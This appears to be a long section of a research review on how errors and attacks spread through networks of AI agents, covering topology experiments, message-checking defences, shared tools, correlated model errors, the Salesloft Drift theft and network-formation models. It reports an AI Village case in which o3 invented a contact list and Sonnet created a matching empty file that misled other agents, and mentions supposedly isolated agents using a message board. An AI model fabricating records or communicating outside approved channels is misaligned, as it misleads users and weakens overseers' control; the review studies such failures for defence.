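*Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* applied Watts–Strogatz rewiring to live models. Eight copies of GPT-4o mini debated test questions while connected in a ring, a ring with a few rewired links, a full network or a random network. Accuracy was similar across all four. On maths problems, the rewired ring reached agreement more steadily than the other networks, which may mean that the rewired links helped corrections spread.

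However, nobody planted an error in these debates. The random network also changed every round, so comparing it with the rewired ring can't separate the effect of wiring from the effect of reshuffling. Eight agents are also too few for a real small-world network. If each agent in the ring had two neighbours, the mean path length was only 2.3 before rewiring, and there were no triangles for the rewired version to preserve.

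The title of a study by Dhayalkar (2026), *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, overstates its evidence. Twelve agents on a complete, ring, star or small-world network estimated how likely a claim was to be true, read a neighbour's estimate and revised their own. After eight rounds, changing the network had shifted the probability that a model gave to false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.82 for changing the model.

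Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate 10,000 agents, including on Watts–Strogatz networks. Two measures of network connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the final average belief. Changing only the wording of messages, for example from neutral to assertive, shifted that average by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model. Even when 10% of agents permanently held a belief of 0.95, the average moved by at most 0.15.

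Every agent in this experiment begins with its own estimate, and each model tends to drift up or down on a claim wherever it is in the network. An error can therefore appear in many agents without spreading between them, so shortcuts make little difference. The agents in the large simulations also read one neighbour per round however many they have, which limits the effect of density much as a fixed message budget does. The result is good evidence about mistakes that many agents are prone to make, but weak evidence about an error that starts in one place. The eight models were also small, with at most nine billion parameters.

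The closest match to the experiment needed here is in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026). They placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks in which every agent had three links. Four networks had short paths and little clustering, and the other four had longer paths, more clustering or both. Pairs of agents scored points by choosing the same letter from a list of ten.

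More competing letters stayed in use in the second group of networks. When agents remembered their last ten interactions, these networks settled faster than those with short paths, after an average of 190 rounds compared with 615, but on several local conventions. When agents remembered only two interactions, these networks settled more slowly, after 926 rounds compared with 419. Agents in tight groups agreed with their partners more often than agents that linked different parts of a network.

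A false claim that behaved like these letters might stay inside a group but also survive there longer. The experiment can't show whether path length or clustering would cause this, because the two changed together. It also didn't test planted errors, since none of the letters was wrong.

### An experiment that would isolate path length

A suitable experiment could use the 1,000 agents with ten links each from the earlier Watts–Strogatz table. Swapping the ends of pairs of links, as before, would keep every agent's degree at ten. Two comparisons would then separate path length from clustering:

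| Comparison | Mean path length | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Ring and ring with 1 link in 64 moved | 50 and about 7 | 0.67 and about 0.64 |
| Ring with 1 link in 4 moved and random network | About 3.6 and 3.2 | About 0.28 and 0.01 |

The first comparison changes path length a lot and clustering very little, and the second does the reverse. Researchers would plant the same false claim in one randomly chosen agent and hold the model, wording and number of messages per link constant. They would count the misled agents after each step as well as at the end, since short paths may change the speed of a cascade without changing its final size.

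They should also choose a claim that spreads moderately easily. A claim that misled a neighbour 5% of the time would soon die out on every network, and one that did so 90% of the time would reach nearly everyone. At 25%, about one gap in 75 on the ring would block the claim, so a cascade that took off would stop after roughly 150 agents on average. With one link in 64 moved, that stretch of the ring would have about 23 shortcut ends. The claim would get through about six of those shortcuts and could then reach most of the network, so the difference between the two networks should be easy to detect.

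A second version could require agents to receive the claim from two neighbours before accepting it. The shortcuts should then do much less to spread it, unless the models sometimes fail to follow the rule.

Cost is no longer a serious obstacle to testing small-world networks. Baumann and Starnini ran cascades among 1,000 live agents on random and hub-dominated networks, which are not strongly clustered as small-world networks are. They obtained similar cascades when they replaced the model with random draws from its measured responses. Researchers could use such draws to test many small-world networks, then check a few with live models.

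### Defences and their cost

Correcting an error early saves work. In one test in *From Spark to Fire*, correcting an error at the second step left an average of one round of contaminated work, while correcting it at the sixth left 3.9 rounds.

The paper's main defence leaves the links unchanged and checks the messages. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns contradictory claims to the sender for correction. In fast mode, it labels uncertain claims as unverified and passes them on. In balanced mode, it verifies the uncertain claims that come from hubs, and in strict mode it verifies them all.

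The table shows averages over three frameworks and several kinds of planted error, compared with asking agents to review their own messages.

| Defence | Runs that kept the error out of the final result | Tokens per usable, error-free result | Time per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Fast | 89% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Balanced | 93% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
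| Strict | 94% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

The strict mode used 87% more tokens than the balanced one and performed one percentage point better, which suggests that an operator with a limited budget should check hubs first. Performance varied between frameworks. In the hardest setting for LangGraph, even the strict mode kept the error out only 77% of the time.

Finding errors isn't enough if they can still reach other agents. Without the step that blocks or returns bad claims, only 3% of runs kept the error out, about the same as with no defence. Two existing security tools kept the error out in more than three quarters of runs, but they blocked too much, and fewer than one run in six produced a usable, error-free result.

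Knowing how a team's agents are linked can also help identify its failures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, analysed 851 records of agent teams at work and found that the type of failure varied with the team's structure. Layered teams tended to lose information between stages, while teams with a central agent tended to have problems checking results. Telling a small model which structure a team had, and which failures are typical of that structure, raised the model's score for identifying failures from 0.17 to 0.35, where 1 would be perfect.

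## Failures that reach many agents through a shared tool or model

Agents that never exchange messages can still fail together if they use the same tool or run on the same model. Analysts often map such agents by linking any two that share a tool. The resulting map has short paths and high clustering, but failures often don't reach the agents through those links.

### Agents and the services they use

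A two-layer network has agents in one layer and services in the other, with each agent linked to every service it uses. Many current deployments fit this description. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted companies for the Australian government and found that few deliberately connect their agents to each other, except in coding tools (*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 2026). Agents in the same company are more likely to interact through shared documents, calendars or code.

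As with the six agents that shared a store, clustering depends on whether the map includes the shared service. If 100 agents use one tool, a map that omits the tool and links its users to each other replaces 100 real links with 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 links between agents. Every agent is then one step from every other, and clustering rises from 0 to 1.

Newman, Strogatz and Watts (2001), in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, worked out the general result for actors who share films, and it applies equally to agents that share tools. Suppose N agents pick tools at random, with an average of μ tools per agent and ν agents per tool. In a large network, once the tools are left out, global clustering and mean path length are about

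C = 1 / (μ + 1) and ℓ = log N / log(μν).

Clustering stays high because two of an agent's neighbours are always linked to each other if they share the same tool with it. Neighbours that share different tools with the agent are almost never linked. A fraction 1/(μ + 1) of neighbour pairs come from a single tool, and this fraction doesn't shrink as the network grows.

With 10,000 agents, three tools per agent and ten agents per tool, clustering is 0.25 and the mean path length is about 2.7. A random network with as many links has clustering of 0.003. The agents' network easily passes the usual test for a small world, although the agents chose their tools at random and have no direct links to each other.

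A fairer null model shuffles which agents use which tools without changing the number of tools per agent or users per tool, and only then removes the tools from the network. Newman and colleagues calculated the clustering this method would produce in four networks of people.

| People linked by | Clustering expected from shuffled memberships | Measured clustering |
|---|---|---|
| A company board | 0.590 | 0.588 |
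| A film | 0.084 | 0.199 |
| A physics paper | 0.192 | 0.452 |
| A biomedical paper | 0.042 | 0.088 |

The directors' high clustering is just a result of boards having several members. Actors and scientists are about twice as clustered as expected, in the scientists' case perhaps because they introduce their collaborators to each other. *Small-World File-Sharing Communities* checked networks built from shared data in the same way and found that their clustering did not come only from the method. Anyone who maps AI agents by their shared tools needs to do this check before calling the result a small world.

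### What can pass through a shared tool

Suppose the 100 agents depend on their one tool and have no backup. If the tool goes down, all 100 fail in one step. The failure spreads through the 100 links from the tool to the agents, not through the 4,950 links between agents, so a map that leaves out the tool doesn't show where the failure began.

Now suppose the tool works but one agent makes an error. If the tool only answers requests, as a stock-price service does, the other 99 agents get the same answers as before and the error does not reach them. The map with 4,950 links would wrongly show all 99 as exposed to the error.

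If the tool stores what agents write, an agent's error can spread in two stages. The agent saves a false claim, and other agents then read and accept it. Suppose the agent saves the claim with probability 0.5, and each of the 99 other agents then reads and accepts it with probability 0.1. On average, the claim directly misleads about five agents (99 × 0.5 × 0.1).

With ninety-nine separate links, each with a transmission probability of 0.05, the error would mislead the same number of agents on average. However, the chance that it misleads nobody is only 0.6% with separate links, compared with 50% with the shared store. When the agent does save the claim to the store, the claim misleads about ten others. The operator can also remove the error from the store by deleting a single entry, provided someone finds it before the other agents read it.

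An agent can also harm others by using up a tool's capacity. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that exhausts a shared daily allowance of API credits although each agent is only trying to do its own task. A single faulty agent could also exhaust the allowance. Suppose 100 agents share 1,000 credits and normally use eight each. If one gets stuck in a loop, the other 99 still need 792 credits, so they would run short once the faulty agent used more than 208. This could happen even though the tool stores nothing and no other agent has made a mistake.

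A stored error spread among agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025 and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

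Reid and colleagues say that the file system spread this belief without any agent sending a message. This claim seems too strong, because o3's request was itself a message and the agents also had a group chat. But the file clearly made the belief harder to correct. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have distinguished Sonnet's empty file from a real contact list.

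### The same mistake without a link

In a common-cause failure, many agents fail for the same outside reason, such as a flaw in the model they all run on. This differs from a cascade, in which one agent's failure causes another's. If the shared model misreads a date format, 100 agents running on it will get the date wrong even if an operator cuts every link between them. Isolating the first agent to fail, which can stop a cascade, therefore doesn't protect the others.

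A shared model can also make cascades worse. Reid and colleagues point out that agents with the same blind spots are less able to correct an error they receive. The transmission probability may therefore be higher between two copies of one model than between two different models.

Companies may choose the same model even if this is bad for them as a group. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still reduce overall welfare. Independent judgements can be better for the group even if they are noisier, because they don't all fail on the same cases. Companies rely too much on one model because they ignore the harm to others, much as agents in the islands model build too few bridges because they ignore the benefits to others.

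Using different models doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that, for many tasks, several models are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases.

### How similar the models' errors are

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested whether separate runs of the same model got the same questions wrong. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. It was 0.59 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral.

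If N agents have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones, and no number of further copies could raise this above 1.5. In the paper's prediction market, ten agents were right 67.6% of the time, while a single agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but the group clearly brought no large gain.

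Niu and colleagues' example assumed independent answers, so correlation this high would undermine its majority votes. If an agent and its 16 neighbours all ran the same model, their 17 answers would count as only about 1.4 independent ones, and the vote would probably fall far short of the 90% target.

Different models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, evaluated more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they chose randomly among three wrong options, they would match 33% of the time.

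*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, which the paper attributes to overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures. But the way the paper measures error could produce much of this correlation. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because each model's forecast is compared with the same outcome, their errors tend to have the same sign. If half the events happened, two models that picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75.

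The choice of baseline also matters for other measures. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that models can appear to agree too often because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones right, and half the questions are hard. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, both will be right or both wrong 70.5% of the time. Using only their overall accuracy of 70%, we would predict 58%.

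An operator who uses a second agent to check the first loses that protection if the two share a flaw or if the question is hard. Switching one agent to another company's model may help with a shared flaw but not with a hard question. The AI Village case shows that a mix of models doesn't guarantee that agents will catch each other's errors.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, an attacker stole data from hundreds of organisations through a single AI chatbot called Drift. Companies used Drift to talk to visitors on their websites, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. For these connections, Drift held OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one program access another without the user's password.

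According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that the attacker accessed Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then entered the cloud systems of Drift, which Salesloft owns, and obtained Drift customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from Salesforce accounts to between 8 and 18 August. They also found that the attacker had used Drift tokens to access a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts.

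The number of victims is uncertain. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while The Record's *Salesloft* reported that Larsen, a Google analyst, knew of at least 700 victims. Cloudflare (2025), itself a victim, says the attack affected hundreds of organisations "through a single integration point".

In the two-layer picture, Drift is a service with a link to each client. Once the attacker had Drift's tokens, every connected client was one step away, whether or not the clients were linked to each other. A map that linked every pair of 700 clients because they all used Drift would have 244,650 links that the attacker didn't need.

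The stolen data could still have helped the attacker move from one client to another. Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mainly wanted to collect passwords and keys. The attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data, replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them.

Three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attacker tried to use a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from, but says it may have come from another Drift client. If it did, the attacker was trying to turn a common-cause failure into a cascade.

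Drift's language model played no known part in the thefts. The attacker needed only the stored tokens, and could have used those of any service with the same access. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) describes a similar attack in June 2026, in which a breach of the business intelligence platform Klue affected at least five security companies through a Salesforce integration. For companies that use AI agents, these attacks are a warning about the access they give the agents, more than about the mistakes that language models make.

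The same central position made the attack easier to stop. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, which cut off the attacker's access to every client's records at once. But the repairs also affected every client, because Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, which removed the chatbot from customers' websites.

### The outages of November 2026

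Several failures in quick succession don't necessarily have a common cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). Microsoft also said its outage did not stem from AI.

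Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. In the Drift case, by contrast, investigators identified both the service that connected the victims and the tokens the attacker had used.

Timing alone is weak evidence that outages are linked. If large outages occurred independently at an average rate of two a week, the chance of a calendar week with seven or more in any given year would be about 1 in 5. At an average of one a week, the chance would be about 1 in 230. We would need to know how often such outages normally occur to tell from the dates whether that week was unusual.

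The NSA's outage may have an indirect connection to AI. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed it to repairs of security flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped find those flaws the month before. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that the rush to fix such flaws can cause glitches. Organisations that depend on the same software may fail around the same time because they all have to repair it at once. However, Clayton's explanation covers only the NSA, and Microsoft had begun deploying its faulty fix in the summer, before the PHP alert.

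## Whether agents that choose their links allow for cascades

An agent that adds a link has reason to consider its own risk of failure, but not the risk it creates for others. If A links to C, a failure that starts with C can reach A's neighbour B, which had no say in the decision. Economists call such a side effect an externality. The new link may also give B access to C, and A ignores that benefit too. Selfish agents can therefore build too many links or too few.

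### The bridge between two islands

The two islands of five agents from the islands model show both effects. Suppose the islands are separate, with δ = 0.8 and C = 1, and two agents consider building a bridge between them. Let x be the expected loss that the bridge adds for each agent. This loss is the same for everyone on an island if any failure that reaches the island spreads to all five agents.

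The builder gains 3.36 from the bridge and pays 1 for it, so it accepts the bridge while x is below 2.36. Each of the other four agents on its island gains 0.64 + 4 × 0.512 = 2.688 and pays nothing. The island's total gain, before any losses from failures, is

3.36 + 4 × 2.688 − 1 = 13.11,

or 2.62 per agent. The island as a whole therefore gains while x is below 2.62.

Between these two values, the builder refuses a bridge that would benefit its island. For example, suppose a failure costs an agent 20, there is a 25% chance of a failure that can reach the island only through the bridge, and the bridge transmits it half the time. Then x is 2.5, and the builder refuses although the island would gain 0.6 in total. This range is wider if the builder is more exposed than its neighbours. If they each face half its added loss, the island gains until the builder's own loss reaches 4.37, but the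 builder still refuses above 2.36.

The result reverses when bridges have a lower cost. At C = 0.3, the builder accepts a loss of up to 3.06, but the island benefits only if the loss is below 2.76. The two limits are equal when C is about 0.67. Below that cost, the builder gains more than its neighbours even after subtracting the cost of the bridge, so it accepts risks that are bad for them on balance.

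Removing indirect benefits makes over-connection much more likely. At C = 1 nobody would build the bridge, because it would bring the builder only 0.8. At C = 0.1 the builder would accept a loss x of up to 0.7, but the island as a whole would gain only if x were below 0.14, because the other four agents would bear the risk without benefiting.

Distant agents can be in a similar position even when indirect links have value. Suppose a third island already has a bridge to another agent on the first island. A new bridge between the first and second islands would bring members of the third an average benefit of only 1.81, because the second island would be three to five steps away. But if failures cross every bridge, the third island would be as exposed to the second as the first island is. If each agent loses 2 for every additional island whose failures can reach it, both builders would still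 want the bridge, but the third island would be worse off. Over-connection is therefore more likely when benefits fade faster with distance than failures do.

### When only direct links have value

Blume, Easley and colleagues, in *Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk*, study agents that benefit only from direct links. Each link is worth a to both of its agents. Once the network has formed, each agent fails at random with probability q, and failures spread with transmission probability β. A failed agent loses all its benefits and also suffers a loss of b. An agent with k links and a total failure probability of φ therefore expects to earn

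a·k·(1 − φ) − b·φ.

The critical number of links per agent is about 1/β. At that number, one failure causes roughly one more. If every agent has clearly more links than this, each has a substantial chance of being connected to a large group through links that would transmit a failure. One random failure in that group then brings the agent down. Blume and colleagues prove that, as a result, no network can give every agent much more than a/β, the value of 1/β links if no agent failed.

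If a network is judged by the payoff of its worst-off agent, the best networks lie just beyond the threshold. One such network consists of separate, fully linked groups with slightly more than 1/β agents each. Networks with randomly chosen partners do worse and can't give every agent a payoff above a/β. In a separate group, an agent fails only if both it and an initial failure belong to the large cluster of agents joined by transmitting links. Just past the threshold, both probabilities are small, and the agent's chance of failing is their product. In a large random network, the large cluster almost certainly contains an initial failure, so any agent in it almost certainly fails.

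Stable networks lie slightly further past the threshold, where most of the payoff is gone. Here a network is stable if no agent would rather drop all its links and no two agents would agree to add one. Two agents considering a new link weigh the benefit and added risk to themselves, but not the added risk to everyone else in their groups. That risk is large because the network is so close to the threshold.

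In the formulas for fully linked groups of equal size, suppose a is a tenth of b·β, q equals β, and both probabilities are extremely small.

| | Links per agent, relative to 1/β | Chance that an agent fails | Payoff, relative to a/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best groups | 1.01 | Less than 0.1% | 1.01 |
| Smallest stable groups | 1.19 | 9% | 0.19 |
| Largest stable groups | 1.21 | 11% | 0 |

Exceeding the best number of links by less than 20% destroys about four fifths of the payoff. If a is a hundredth of b·β, the smallest stable groups keep about 5% of a/β.

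These results hold in the limit of tiny probabilities and very large networks, so they don't give a safe number of links for a team of 20 agents. They also leave out any benefit from indirect links, so the best design under their assumptions has dense groups with no links between them.

### When agents want to stay connected

Agents do far better in a game in which they benefit from everyone they can still reach after an attack. *Strategic Network Formation with Attack and Immunization* (Goyal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2015) describes such a game. An agent can buy links without the other agent's consent and can also buy complete protection. An attacker then destroys one unprotected agent, and the attack spreads along links between unprotected agents, destroying every agent it reaches. Each survivor earns 1 for every agent in its connected part of the network, including itself.

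Suppose 100 agents form a star, each spoke pays 2 for its link, and the hub pays 3 for protection. An attack destroys one spoke and leaves the other 99 agents connected. Each spoke survives with probability 98/99, so it expects to earn 99 × 98/99 − 2 = 96, and the hub earns 99 − 3 = 96. The total is 9,600, compared with 9,802 for the same star with no attacks and no protection. If the hub dropped its protection, a single attack would destroy the whole network.

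No agent in this star would do better by changing its links or its protection, even if the attacker always strikes where it can destroy the most agents. If a spoke linked to another spoke, the two would form the largest unprotected group and become the target, and this risk discourages spokes from adding links that would spread a cascade.

Agents may buy some redundant links, but not many, to stay connected after an attack. Goyal and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with n agents has at most 2n − 4 links. For 100 agents that is 196 links, while a star connects them with 99 and has no redundant links. In an experiment with more than 100 people, the network came close to an equilibrium.

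*Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation Under Attack* (Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich, 2026) shows that agents can lose little to an attacker in equilibrium. The total payoff of n agents falls short of n² by an amount that grows only in proportion to n, as it does without an attacker. This result covers equilibria with at least one link and one protected agent, when a link costs more than 1 and the costs of links and protection don't grow with the network. It holds for attackers that strike at random, destroy as many agents as possible or try to minimise the survivors' total payoff.

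However, the agents know the attacker's rule and can plan around it. In one example from Doubez and colleagues, an agent buys a link only because it makes a different group the more attractive target. They also construct an attacker whose rule leads to equilibria where the total payoff grows only in proportion to n, as in a network without links. Someone who writes malicious instructions for AI agents is unlikely to announce a rule in advance, so the favourable result may not carry over.

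Protection is less important if attacks don't always spread. *Network Formation under Random Attack and Probabilistic Spread* (Chen, Jabbari and colleagues, 2019) removes the option to buy protection and lets an attack on a random agent cross each link with a fixed probability. If attacks always spread, every attack on a star network destroys all of it. In a star of 100 agents with a transmission probability of 0.1, the hub survives 89% of attacks, and when it does, all the agents except the one attacked stay connected.

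In this game, an equilibrium among n agents has at most on the order of n log n links. A denser network would contain a group that almost always survives or fails as a whole. An agent in that group could save the cost of one of its links by dropping it, without losing contact with anyone. If the number of links grows only in proportion to n, any equilibrium with links also keeps a fixed share of the payoff possible without attacks.

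Part of the contrast with Blume and colleagues comes from what agents value. In the games with attacks, a link that keeps two parts of the network connected also benefits the agents on both sides. The risk differs too. Only one agent is attacked in those games, however large the network is, whereas every agent in Blume and colleagues' model may fail at random, so a larger connected group contains more possible starting points for a cascade. Accidental errors by AI agents are more like these random failures, since each additional agent is another potential source of errors.

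### Failures caused by lost confidence

Agents may also leave their partners because they expect others to leave. In *Network Formation and Systemic Risk* (Erol and Vohra, 2014), each link is a joint project that turns out well with probability α and badly otherwise. After seeing the results, each agent either continues with all its projects or leaves them all. An agent leaves if it expects too many of its partners to leave, and its departure may cause others to leave too.

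In the main version, one bad project makes everyone connected to it leave. An agent with d links in a connected group that has e links in total therefore earns an amount proportional to d·α^e. In a fully linked group, e is d(d + 1)/2. If any set of agents can coordinate a change of links, they form separate groups of the size that maximises this payoff, and the resulting network is efficient. Each agent has to account for the risk its links create for others in its group, because any failure there also affects that agent.

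More reliable links lead to larger groups. The values below follow from Erol and Vohra's formulas for 55 agents:

| Chance that a link turns out well | Group size | Chance that a given group fails | Chance that all 55 agents fail | Payoff per agent (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 40% | 1 in 23,000 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 11 | 42% | 1 in 72 | 5.8 |

With the safer links, all 55 agents fail together about 300 times as often, yet each agent's expected payoff more than doubles. A higher chance of total failure therefore doesn't prove that the agents have linked too much.

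Agents form too many links when failures spread weakly. Erol and Vohra consider a case in which an agent whose own projects all turn out well leaves only when every partner has left. If links turn out well 98.5% of the time, nearly all agents in a large stable network have 65 links, although 33 would be best for the group. Each link adds a little risk for the partner's other partners, but that risk rarely spreads back to the agent that added the link.

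Agents that expect a common-cause failure have no reason to limit their links. Erol and Vohra find that if all projects succeed or fail together, everyone links to everyone, because having fewer links gives no protection. A dense network of agents that run on the same model might therefore be a reasonable response to a risk they can't avoid. It would still be dangerous if the agents had overlooked errors that start with one of them.

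### When links are the protection

Links can also prevent failures by providing backups. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, study firms that need several inputs and have several possible suppliers for each. A firm can produce only if at least one working link leads to a working supplier of every input. With m inputs, n suppliers per input and a probability s that a link works, the share r of firms that can produce in a very long supply chain satisfies

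r = (1 − (1 − s·r)ⁿ)^m.

For two inputs with two suppliers each, this equation has a solution above zero only if s is at least 27/32, or about 84.4%. About 86% of firms can produce at s = 85%, but almost none can at 84% if the chain is long enough. A third supplier for each input lowers the critical value to about 65%.

Firms can pay to make their links more reliable, but part of the benefit goes to their customers and to firms further down the chain. Elliott and colleagues find that, for a range of costs, selfish firms invest just enough to keep the network at the point where a tiny drop in the reliability of all links stops almost all production. A planner choosing everyone's investments would never leave the network so close to collapse. As in Blume and colleagues' model, selfish choices leave the network vulnerable, but here the cause is too little investment in links. An AI agent that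 needs several services for a task, each with a backup, faces a similar problem.

Lombardi, Ciardiello and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures*, also find that agents form too few links. They add random failures to the connections model, but the failures don't spread, so a new link can't reduce anyone else's benefits and may give others a route around a failed agent. With four agents, δ = 0.8 and a 90% chance that each survives, the efficient network is a ring when links cost between about 0.13 and 0.27 per agent, and a star when they cost between about 0.27 and 1.11. But the agent at the centre of the star will keep its links only if each costs it no more than 0.65, so between 0.65 and 1.11 the star is efficient but not stable.

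### Charges, limits and protected hubs

One remedy is to charge agents for the exposure their links create. In the two islands without indirect benefits, suppose C is 0.1 and x is 0.5. The builder gains 0.2 from the bridge, while the other four agents on its island lose 2 in total. If the builder were charged 2, it would not build the bridge.

The charge must also account for benefits. In the original example with C = 1 and x = 2.5, the builder refuses because it would lose 0.14, but the other four agents would gain 0.75 in total, so they could pay the builder to accept. A charge of 10, based on exposure alone, would make a useful bridge even less likely. When links serve mainly as backups, as in Elliott and colleagues' model, the right charge may be a subsidy. Lombardi and colleagues also suggest letting agents share link costs, though they note that this can't help when an improvement requires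 changing several links at once.

Limits on the number of links are simpler. If every agent has fewer than 1/β links, where β is the transmission probability, a failure that passes by contact stays below the spread threshold. At β = 0.1, each agent could have up to nine links. But this rule can be stricter than necessary. In the earlier network of 20 islands, the hub has 23 links, so the rule would require β to be below 0.043, although the network's critical value is about 0.17. Limiting only bridges would leave the dense groups intact, but it would also remove backup routes and some bridges that are worth their risk.

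A third remedy is to protect hubs, as in the star with 100 agents. This may be the most practical of the three, since checking messages at hubs has also worked well in experiments with language models. But protection can change which links agents choose. *Network Hazard* (Erol, 2024) studies agents that expect an authority to step in and reduce the spread of failures. These agents have less reason to avoid connecting to central agents, so the network becomes more concentrated and more vulnerable to the central agents' own failures. If the chains of links are long, the interventions require few resources and the agents are similar enough, average payoffs are lower and vary more than they would without intervention.

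Erol and Vohra describe a related problem in which many separate groups link to an agent that bad projects don't affect directly. If too many of these groups fail, the agent leaves too, which causes the remaining groups to fail. A protected hub therefore needs a limit on how many groups depend on it, unless its protection is as complete as in Goyal and colleagues' game.

### When an operator chooses the links

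A company that chooses links for the total benefit of its agents doesn't need to charge them for exposure, because it can decide directly how many bridges to build and which hubs to check. Protecting a hub can't lead the agents to add links to it, although the company's developers might add some because they consider the hub safe.

The externality returns when several companies choose their agents' links. A company that connects its agents to a risky partner may expose its other partners to that risk, just as the new bridge exposed the third island.

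| Remedy | Agents choose their own links | One operator chooses all links | Several operators choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for exposure, less benefits to others | Useful if someone can estimate both | Unnecessary | Useful for links between companies |
| Limit on links or bridges | Someone has to enforce it | Part of the design | Each can limit its own, but not its partners' |
| Protected hubs | May attract more links | Available without that response | Other companies may come to depend on them |

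An operator can still choose badly if it misjudges the risk. Lombardi and colleagues calculate the effect of such mistakes for 30 agents with δ = 0.5 and a link cost of 0.08, where the operator chooses among networks in which agents fall into groups and link to everyone outside their own group. An operator that expects 90% of agents to survive builds all 435 possible links, and if only 30% survive, the result is worse than having no network. An operator that expects 30% to survive when 90% do builds 81 links and loses about 31% of the payoff it could have had. Underestimating survival never leaves the operator worse off than building nothing. Failures don't spread in this model. If they did, the extra links built by an operator that overestimates survival could do further damage by transmitting them.

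Operators also control only the links they know about. A limit on approved links would not have covered the message board that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents used in July 2026.
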